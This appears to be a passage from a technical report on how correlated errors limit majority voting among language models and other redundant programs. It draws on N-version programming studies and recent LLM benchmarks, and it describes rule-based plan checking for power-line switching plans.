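| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 41 |

For two weak models, improving accuracy may help more than increasing diversity, but for two strong ones, almost all of the false agreement comes from the correlation. A designer should still compare the total rate of false agreement, because a less correlated pair can have a higher one. For example, replacing one of the models that has a 10% error rate with a less similar one that has a 20% error rate raises false agreement slightly, from 4.6% to 5%, even though r falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

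If r is unknown, the error rates set only loose limits on false agreement. It cannot exceed the smaller of p_1 and p_2, and it cannot be less than p_1 + p_2 − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. If both models have a 10% error rate, it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. If each model passes 70% of unsafe plans, for example, at least 40% of unsafe plans must pass both.

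The error rates also limit r. For models with error rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible r is 0.69, which occurs when the weaker model shares every mistake the better one makes. A designer who expects total overlap to give r = 1 would mistake 0.69 for partial overlap. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report r as a fraction of its maximum.

When two models write whole plans instead of giving verdicts, the formula gives the rate at which both are wrong. That rate is an upper limit on how often they propose the same wrong plan.

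### How many votes a group is worth

For more than two models, designers often summarise the overlap in errors as *effective votes*, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones. From here on, error rates are shares of all requests.

The derivation compares how much the share of wrong votes varies from one request to the next. For a single model with error rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). For k independent models it is p(1 − p)/k, because their errors partly cancel out. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is

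p(1 − p)/k · (1 + (k − 1)r),

a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why extra agents may not make a majority more reliable. The variance of n independent voters equals this when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Models | Effective votes at r = 0.1 | Effective votes at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
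| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

The number of effective votes never exceeds 1/r, however many models vote. At r = 0.4, going from five models to a hundred adds about half an effective vote. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) derived this limit for large collections of ordinary classifiers, using a deliberately rough argument.

In practice, pairs of models differ in how strongly their errors correlate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts the average correlation over all pairs into the formula, then checks the result with a method that does not assume equal correlations. It divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations. That eigenvalue is 1 if no errors are correlated and k if all the models always err together, so the result ranges from k effective votes down to one.

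Effective votes are a good guide to whether another similar model is worth paying for. They do not give the vote's error rate, and putting them into Condorcet's formula as if they were real voters is a mistake. Repeated samples from one model show why. They don't influence one another, but their errors are correlated across requests because some requests are harder than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the correlation as the variance of the model's accuracy between requests, divided by a(1 − a), where a is its average accuracy.

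Suppose a model has a 90% chance of picking the right answer on four requests in five, and a 40% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 80% and r is 0.25, so a large number of samples is equivalent to four effective votes. A majority of even three independent voters with 80% accuracy would be right 89.6% of the time. But a large vote among this model's samples settles on its most common answer, which is right only on the easier requests, so accuracy stays at 80% despite the four effective votes.

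Calculating an error rate from a correlation requires an assumption about how the errors arise. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each model has a hidden score on each request and is wrong if that score is too low. In this model, the score combines a part that all the models share, which is how easy the request is, with a random part of the model's own, and both parts follow a bell curve. As the pool grows, the random parts average out but the shared part remains, so the majority is still wrong on requests where the shared part is low enough.

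Under this assumption, the error rate of even the best possible decision rule, given unlimited models with equal error rates p < ½, falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. For models with 10% error and r = 0.4, ρ is about 0.69 and the floor is 6.2%. With independent errors the error rate would go to zero.

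Here ρ differs from r, the correlation in the visible pattern of right and wrong answers. Using r = 0.4 in the formula instead of ρ gives a floor of 2.1%, a third of the true figure. Chen (2026) admits in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that an earlier version of the analysis made this mistake.

### When every model fails

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of requests on which every model in the pool is wrong. It limits what any method of choosing between the models can achieve, as Chen proves in a few lines:

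1. Take any rule whose output is always one of the models' own answers.
2. On a share β of requests, all of those answers are wrong, so the rule's output is wrong too.
3. The rule can therefore be right on at most 1 − β of requests.

A chooser that always picked a right answer when there was one would reach this ceiling exactly. The proof covers majority and weighted votes. It also covers routers, which send each request to the model most likely to handle it well, and cascades, which ask a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low.

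The ceiling does not apply to a rule that can produce an answer none of the models gave. For example, voting on each step separately could in principle produce a correct plan when every model's own plan is wrong. If the models discuss a request before voting, the ceiling depends on how often they are all wrong after the discussion.

β also shows how much a pool could gain over its best member. If the best model is wrong on 5% of requests and all of the models are wrong on 3%, no choosing rule can improve accuracy by more than two percentage points. A low β does not mean that a rule will achieve the possible gain, since the rule still has to work out which model is right.

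Chen turns this into a test that a team can run before building anything. Suppose a team tries its models on 200 labelled requests and every model fails on the same ten. The observed rate of shared failure is 5%, but the team can be 95% confident only that β is at least 2.7%. A rule that chooses among the models' answers can then be right at most 97.3% of the time. If the best single model is right 94% of the time, a vote or router can add at most 3.3 points, and the team can weigh that gain against the cost of adding one.

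For a safety-critical planner, the upper confidence limit on β, the rate at which all the models are wrong together, matters more. When there are only two possible answers, models that are all wrong must agree, so β is the rate at which a unanimity rule accepts a wrong answer. If 300 randomly chosen requests produced no co-failures, the 95% upper limit on β would still be about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that β is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled requests with no co-failures. When there are many possible plans, the models can all be wrong but choose different plans, so β is only an upper limit on the rate of unanimous error.

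### Pairwise correlation does not settle the matter

Measuring the correlation between each pair of models is not enough to calculate how a pool of three or more will behave, because pools with the same pairwise correlations can behave very differently.

If three models are each wrong on 10% of requests and each pair is wrong together on 4%, the correlation between any two models' errors is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or one third, and the three models are worth 1.8 effective votes. Two different pools fit these figures. In the first, all the joint failures fall on the same requests, so all three models fail together on 4% of requests and each fails alone on another 6%. In the second, the three models never all fail on the same request, so each pair fails together on a separate 4%. Each model belongs to two pairs, so it shares a failure on 8% of requests and fails alone on 2%.

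| Share of requests | Joint failures coincide | No request defeats all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 78% | 82% |
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 6% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 12% |
| All three wrong | 4% | 0% |
| **Majority accepts a wrong answer** | 4% | 12% |
| **Unanimity accepts a wrong answer** | 4% | 0% |

Joint failures might coincide if one cause, such as the out-of-date diagram, misleads every model. They might stay separate if each pair has a weakness that the third model lacks. For example, two models might share training data while a different two share a badly worded prompt. If the failures coincide, requiring unanimity instead of a majority adds no safety. If they stay separate, unanimity removes every wrong decision, while a majority vote is worse than using one model. A designer can't tell from the pairwise figures which kind of pool they have.

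Mathematicians knew that shared errors affect majority votes well before language models. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) calculated that when three jurors are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, their majority can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. Independent jurors would reach 84%, so positive correlation can help a majority by concentrating the errors in fewer cases. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed every way in which three classifiers could each get six of ten cases right. Two of the arrangements have identical pairwise figures, but the majority is right on four cases in one and eight in the other.

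Even zero correlation between each pair of models' errors does not guarantee that the errors are independent across all the models. In Chen's example, three models are each wrong half of the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. Yet all three could fail together on a quarter of requests or on none.

Estimates based on pairs of models can become less accurate as the pool grows. Suppose a common cause makes every model err on 3.6% of requests, and on the rest each model errs independently 6.7% of the time. Each model is again wrong on 10% of requests, and both models in any pair are wrong on 4%. β stays at about 3.6% however many models are added. The bell-curve assumption, fitted to the same pairs, predicts a β of 0.4% for ten models and nearly zero for a very large pool. An engineer who relied on it would think a unanimous vote of ten models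 about eight times safer than it was. Chen proves that the ratio of the actual β to the predicted one grows without limit as the pool grows.

Once the models' answers are labelled, an engineer can take the table of right and wrong answers used to calculate r and count how often all the models failed and how often a majority did. This takes little extra work, so it makes sense to rely on those counts and use r only as a rough description.

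### What agreement shows without labels

Labelling plans takes a lot of work, because an expert has to judge whether each one is safe. Engineers can measure how often the models agree without labels, but they can learn little from this about which models are right. In both of the pools above, all three models agree on 82% of requests, and each model is the lone dissenter on 6%. Yet the dissenter is always wrong in one pool and right two times out of three in the other.

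A third pool, in which each model errs independently 6.4% of the time, would produce the same pattern. Statistical methods that estimate error rates from agreement usually assume independence, so their estimates would match this pool, in which a unanimous answer is wrong about three times in 10,000 requests. If the joint failures actually coincide, the true rate is 4%. Gorbett and colleagues make the same criticism of Dawid–Skene, a standard method of this kind, which can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

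Their own method finds some shared errors with certainty and without labels. It uses pairs of complementary claims, of which exactly one must be true, such as "Opening B1 cuts off the hospital" and "Opening B1 leaves the hospital supplied". Each model judges the two claims separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if no one has labelled which one is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

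Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. A flip is consistent, so it looks the same as a correct answer.

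The hospital plan would escape detection in this way. Two models that read the out-of-date diagram would both accept the claim that opening B1 leaves the hospital supplied and reject the claim that it cuts the hospital off. Their answers would contain no contradiction. If opening B1 did leave the hospital supplied, the same answers would be correct, so no analysis of the models' verdicts alone could show whether they were right or wrong.

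The same reasoning shows that the floor is the best lower limit available without further assumptions. When both models accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false. When they accept only one claim in common, that claim may be true. The only certain upper limit is the share of pairs on which they accept at least one claim in common. If that share is 91% in the example, the verdicts show only that false agreement lies between 6% and 91%.

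A high floor is therefore a clear warning that the models share errors, but a low floor is only weak evidence that they don't. Training a model to answer complementary claims consistently pushes the floor towards zero, even if its mistakes only change from contradictions to flips. The floor is more useful for deciding whether to add a filter that discards self-contradictory answers, because it is the share of false claims on which the filter would remove an error that both models make.

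The guarantee also depends on how engineers write the pairs. Line L2 has a supply at each end, so "L2 receives current through B3" and "L2 receives current through B4" are both true, though they may look like alternatives. Two models that accepted both would raise the floor without making a mistake. A model with a habit of answering "yes" also raises it. Those errors are real, but they may reflect the habit more than a misunderstanding, and rewording the question might remove them.

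## How often different models make the same mistake

Software engineers took majority votes among separately written programs long before anyone did so with language models. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1977, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's output. Advocates assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

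By the 1980s, safety-critical systems depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Both systems used the programs' output only when the programs agreed, so the main remaining danger was a mistake that both programs made.

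### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same Pascal program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests.

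Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with these individual failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Even programs written far apart failed together, with one from Virginia and one from California failing on the same 325 tests. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. When they asked the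 students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that supporters of N-version programming had misrepresented their work, and stressed that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. They had originally concluded that voting may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that voting fails.

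### Why people who never met fail together

Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation at about the same time. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make failures coincide. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

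E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance over inputs. The term (E[θ])² is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on half of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead they fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the programmers had no teacher or textbook in common.

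Littlewood and Miller later extended the argument to programs written by different methods. The covariance of the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. For a pool of planners, the aim would be to find models that tend to fail on different requests, which is a stricter condition than having different makers.

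### Whether three versions are still worth having

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but don't necessarily remove it. In 1997, Hatton argued that three programs of ordinary quality would outperform a single program built with the same total effort, even though their failures overlap. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against the 1986 data. An average program failed on about 698 tests in a million, while an average group of three with majority voting failed on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that voting would have been over 600 times better than a single program.

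Part of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for about half of all failures. Without that program, the gain fell to 11-fold.

Hatton also expected voting to help more as the individual programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues found this pattern, with some fluctuation, when they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data. In a later experiment with 20 programs, however, voting helped least when single programs were most reliable. It halved failures in that condition and cut them by a factor of up to 64 in others, depending on which sensor faults the researchers simulated. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a project will follow.

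### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Each of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

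More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The cause was usually a mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle contains them for some triangles. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

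Even so, majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Voting fails on those tests whenever at least two of the three programs share this mistake, which accounts for nearly all the failures that remained after voting. As in 1986, a single bad program produced more than half of the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. An engineer who could discard that program would therefore gain much less from voting. The programs by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance tests never failed, so choosing that agent would have worked better than voting.

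Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems instead of one. Their twelve models were smaller or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. When they paired programs written for the same problem, 66% of the pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

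A vote of five programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%. These single-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening and so supplied more of the groups.

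### How much language models' answers overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for question answering. It analysed existing answers from 349 open models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and from 71 models to another 14,000. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the 349-model set and 60% in the 71-model set. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

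Mistaken models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Random choice is still the relevant comparison for anyone who hopes that mistaken models will contradict each other.

Kohli measured how many effective votes a panel of nine models was worth. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct.

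The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine models together gave 2.2 effective votes, and the first five alone gave almost 2.0. The figure for three other tasks was 2.0 to 2.5. Human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tasks with human labels.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. On another 22 items, every model was wrong but they did not all choose the same wrong answer, so a rule requiring unanimity would have returned no answer.

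The 90.9% figure should not be applied directly to planners, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and an answer marked wrong on such an item may be a defensible reading. But the figure shows that unanimous agreement among models can be much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if the models made errors independently.

### A vote against the best single model

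Like the pool that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, Kohli's panel scored below its best member on two of the three tasks with human labels, and matched it on the third. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) also found that a panel scored below its best member. They tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, ranging from older models such as Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

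| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (Kohli, main test) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relation between two sentences (Kohli, second collection) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Manrique and colleagues attribute the law result to correlated errors. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Differences in quality also matter, because every model had an equal vote and the weakest answered only 58% of the questions correctly. The vote scored about ten points above the models' average of 75%, but a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if the 15 models had erred independently. The comparison with the best model also assumes that the engineers know which model that is, and they need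 labelled cases to find out.

Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, or estimating the models' error rates statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and a panel of independent models, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

### Questions that defeat every model

The best evidence on the co-failure rate comes from Chen, who studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in June 2026. The programming test included 18 of the 67 models, and the multiple-choice science test included 52.

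| Task | Every model wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% to 3% |
| Graduate science, open answers | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

In mathematics, the bell-curve estimate of the co-failure rate, based on pairwise correlations, was 2.1%, but the true rate was about 2.5 times higher. The estimate was accurate for pools of two models, and the gap between the estimated and true rates widened as Chen added models, as the theory predicts.

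Some of the 17 mathematics failures may be grading errors. A wrong answer key, or a correct answer in a format the grading program cannot read, makes every model look wrong. The best single model scored only 83.6% on these problems, which seems low for models of this generation. Chen had already corrected one such fault in an earlier grader, which marked down models that gave long answers.

For every multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from the same questions, every model missed the same ten of the 79 that could be fully graded. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since 52 models choosing at random among four options would all miss a question only about once in three million times. The open questions were also harder, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

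Manrique and colleagues also found a low co-failure rate on multiple-choice questions, with 5 of 305 missed by all 15 models. But a planner that writes its own list of actions is doing something closer to answering an open-ended question, so low rates on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence that a pool of planners is safe.

On the multiple-choice science questions, a perfect method of choosing a model for each question would have scored 100%, compared with 84.6% for the best single model, but real methods may gain very little. Chen tried four automatic methods on a mixture of easier benchmarks, where perfect choices would have beaten the best model by 4.4 points. The best of the four gained about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

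### Whether mixing companies helps

Choosing models from different companies, as engineers often do, makes their errors only slightly less correlated. The table converts each measured correlation into effective votes for a panel of three. Gorbett and colleagues compared model families, which mostly correspond to companies, and Chen compared providers.

| Measurement | Correlation, same family or company | Correlation, different ones | Effective votes of three models |
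|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.7, rising to 2.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.6, rising to 1.8 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.5, rising to 1.6 |
| Chen, hard multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.7 in both cases |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. The oldest model, GPT-J, dates from 2021. Their figures for families come from *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true, rather than from the models' written answers. The results may therefore not apply exactly to models that vote in text.

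In that study, the lower correlation hardly reduced the errors that got past both models. With the simpler probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With the logistic probe, mixing families raised the figure slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made mixing look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing lowered the rate by about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other.

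Individual pairs varied far more than the family averages, from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring models' shared errors on labelled requests can therefore help an engineer much more than choosing them by company. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar spread in the programs they tested. On their scale, where 0 means independence, the least correlated pair of models scored 0.80 and the average was 2.04.

Models from different companies can also be connected. Kim and colleagues found that text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

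Using different models helps more clearly when they are about equally good. Chen selected six models with similar accuracy and compared voting among different models with voting among repeated samples of the best one. The correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated samples. With three votes each, the mixed group was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. In mathematics, where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

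Chen combined 15 models into all 455 possible groups of three, without regard to quality. On average, an equal vote among the three scored 10 points lower than the group's best model on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. For a planner, it seems better to start with the most accurate model and add another only if it is nearly as accurate and fails on different requests.

### What causes the overlap

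**Training data.** Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they may learn the same errors and miss the same facts. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly by training otherwise identical models on separate data. Kim and colleagues come closest, with a statistical analysis that separates the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. In the collection of 349 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by 7.6.

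In the collection of 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did, while sharing a company added only 2 points. Manrique and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Colombian law, where Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models may be converging on the same knowledge, or the questions they still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer.

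Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure. They counted failures on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, so the two results are hard to compare. An engineer cannot assume that either pattern holds for plans.

Changing the style of the prompt made little difference. Nogueira and colleagues used a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs written from different prompts failed together almost as often as programs written from the same prompt. Kohli's panel had about the same number of effective votes under three versions of the prompt. But neither study changed the information in the prompt, and rewording a request would not correct the out-of-date network diagram.

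Models sometimes make the same mistake because their input is ambiguous or incomplete. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models missed. One referred to an official resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but models tend to choose a specific option instead. Ron and colleagues traced some program failures to a passage of the specification that allows two ways of measuring an angle. Problems with the input are the easiest causes to remove because engineers control it, but the researchers found them by inspecting individual cases and did not measure how much of the overall correlation they explain.

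Kohli tried to separate item difficulty from other causes of shared errors by simulating voters who were independent but, like the real models, made more errors on items that divided the human annotators. In the main test, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. With a finer scale of difficulty, it explained 13% to 34%, depending on the task. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models. An item may be easy for people but hard for every model because all the models lack the same knowledge, and the simulation cannot distinguish this from other shared causes.

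### Shared errors in actions

Most of these experiments use questions with short answers. The programming experiments are closer to planning, because a program, like a plan, is a long structured output that can go wrong in many ways. Having many ways to go wrong did less to prevent shared failures than one might hope, since about 18 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Planners could likewise share a wrong idea of what it means to isolate a line and agree on a plan based on it.

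*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) measured shared errors in actions. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave daily advice on 24 large US stocks without seeing one another's answers. When all three said either "buy" or "sell" about a stock, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market fell. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority correctly predicted the price's direction over the following month 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent voters.

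The correlation is high mainly because the models nearly always recommended the same action. Three advisers who always say "buy" will be right and wrong on the same days, whatever their reasons. The study also excludes cases where any model recommended holding the stock, which removes one way for the models to disagree. It covers one market and one trading system, and price movements are far less predictable than the effect of opening a breaker.

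Planners could have a similar bias towards acting. If three models nearly always produce a switching plan when asked for one, their agreement is weak evidence that the work should go ahead. A test of a planner pool should therefore include requests that the models should decline, such as a job on a line that does not exist or one that would cut off the hospital whichever breaker opens. The engineers can then count how often all the models propose a plan anyway.

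## How fixed rules check a plan before it runs

A plan check works through a plan using rules that people wrote in advance. It rejects the early-earthing plan even if every planner in the pool proposed it, because the result doesn't depend on how many planners agree. The same plan, rules and starting state always give the same result, so engineers can test the checking program thoroughly before they rely on it.

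### What the program needs to know

The program needs a simplified model of the world, usually made up of facts and the actions that change them. In PDDL, one file describes the types of object and the available actions, and a second lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

For the power line, the *state* records which breakers and switches are open. The program works out other facts from these. L2 is live if B4 is closed, or if B1 and B3 are both closed. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *effects*, which change the state:

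| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker | The breaker is closed | The breaker is open |
| Confirm zero voltage on L2 | L2 is dead | L2 counts as tested |
| Close E2 | E2 is open and L2 is dead | L2 is earthed |

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the plan passes through. The invariant here is that the hospital has a supply, which the program treats as true while B1 is closed.

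*Order rules* restrict the sequence of actions. For example, a voltage test must come before E2 closes, and no breaker may close between the two. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. G(hospital supplied) means that the hospital must always be supplied, and (E2 open) U (L2 tested) means that the earthing switch E2 must stay open until L2 has been tested.

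Adding a fact to the state often turns an order rule into a precondition. If the test makes "L2 tested" true and closing any breaker makes it false, the program only has to check that fact before E2 closes. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, compiles its constraints into the planning problem, so any valid plan for the compiled problem satisfies them.

Some ordering rules require a later action. For example, whenever the crew opens a breaker, they must later attach a warning tag to it. A plan breaks this rule only if it ends with an opened breaker still untagged.

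Real networks also need numerical rules. Opening one line shifts current onto others and can overload them, so the check has to calculate the flows. The switching problem in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* also limits how much a plan may switch.

### Checking the three power-line plans

For a plan without branches, the check is a short loop:

```
check(plan, start, goal):
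    state = start
    for each step i in plan:
        if a precondition of step i is false in state:
            reject at step i, naming the precondition
        if step i breaks an order rule, given the earlier steps:
            reject at step i, naming the rule
        state = state after the effects of step i
        if an invariant is false in state:
            reject at step i, naming the invariant
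    if the goal is false, or a required later action is missing:
        reject at the end
    accept
```

At the start, B1, B3 and B4 are closed and E2 is open. The goal is that L2 is dead and earthed.

| Step | Correct plan | Early-earthing plan | Hospital plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open B3: passes, L2 still live through B4 | Open B3: passes | Open B1: **rejected**, the hospital has no supply |
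| 2 | Open B4: passes, L2 dead | Close E2: **rejected**, L2 is live | |
| 3 | Confirm zero voltage: passes | | |
| 4 | Close E2: passes, goal reached | | |

The step at which the check rejects the hospital plan depends on the network model. The hospital might draw current back through L2 while B3 and B4 are both closed, in which case a check using a more detailed model would reject the plan at step 2, when B4 opens.

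The step at which the check rejects a plan also depends on which rules the engineers wrote. Suppose they forgot to write a rule for the hospital but required B3 and B4 to be open before E2 closes. The check would then reject the hospital plan only at step 4, because B3 is still closed. The delay does no harm in a simulation, since no real breaker has moved.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop like this for household robots. One of its rules lets a robot pick up an object only if it has found one and its hand is empty. The check is about 250 lines of Python, doesn't call a language model and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. It tests preconditions but not the goal, so an empty plan would pass. LexiCon's checker also tests the goal once the simulation reaches the final state.

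Bui and colleagues tested the rules by adding the check to several planners and using a separate simulator to determine which steps succeeded. The success rate per step rose by up to 11 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguard, but by only 2 points for their own planner, which already applies the rules while planning.

Naming the broken rule also makes a plan less work to repair. "L2 is still live through B4" gives a planner more information than "invalid plan". When a step fails during execution, the SAGE planner rewrites only the rest of the failed subtask, using the check to determine the current state and test the new steps. It recovered from deliberately introduced failures as reliably as planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model.

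### Simulating, verifying and monitoring

Simulation has to assume how each action turns out. In the simulated power line, the voltage test always reads zero once the breakers are open. The real meter might show a voltage because a breaker has stuck or because the diagram omits a source of supply. A better plan branches after the test, with one step to close E2 if the reading is zero and another to stop and call the control room if it isn't.

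| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one plan | One sequence of states, before execution | Actions may turn out differently |
| Verifying every branch | Every path the plan allows, before execution | The model of the world may be wrong, and the proof may not finish |
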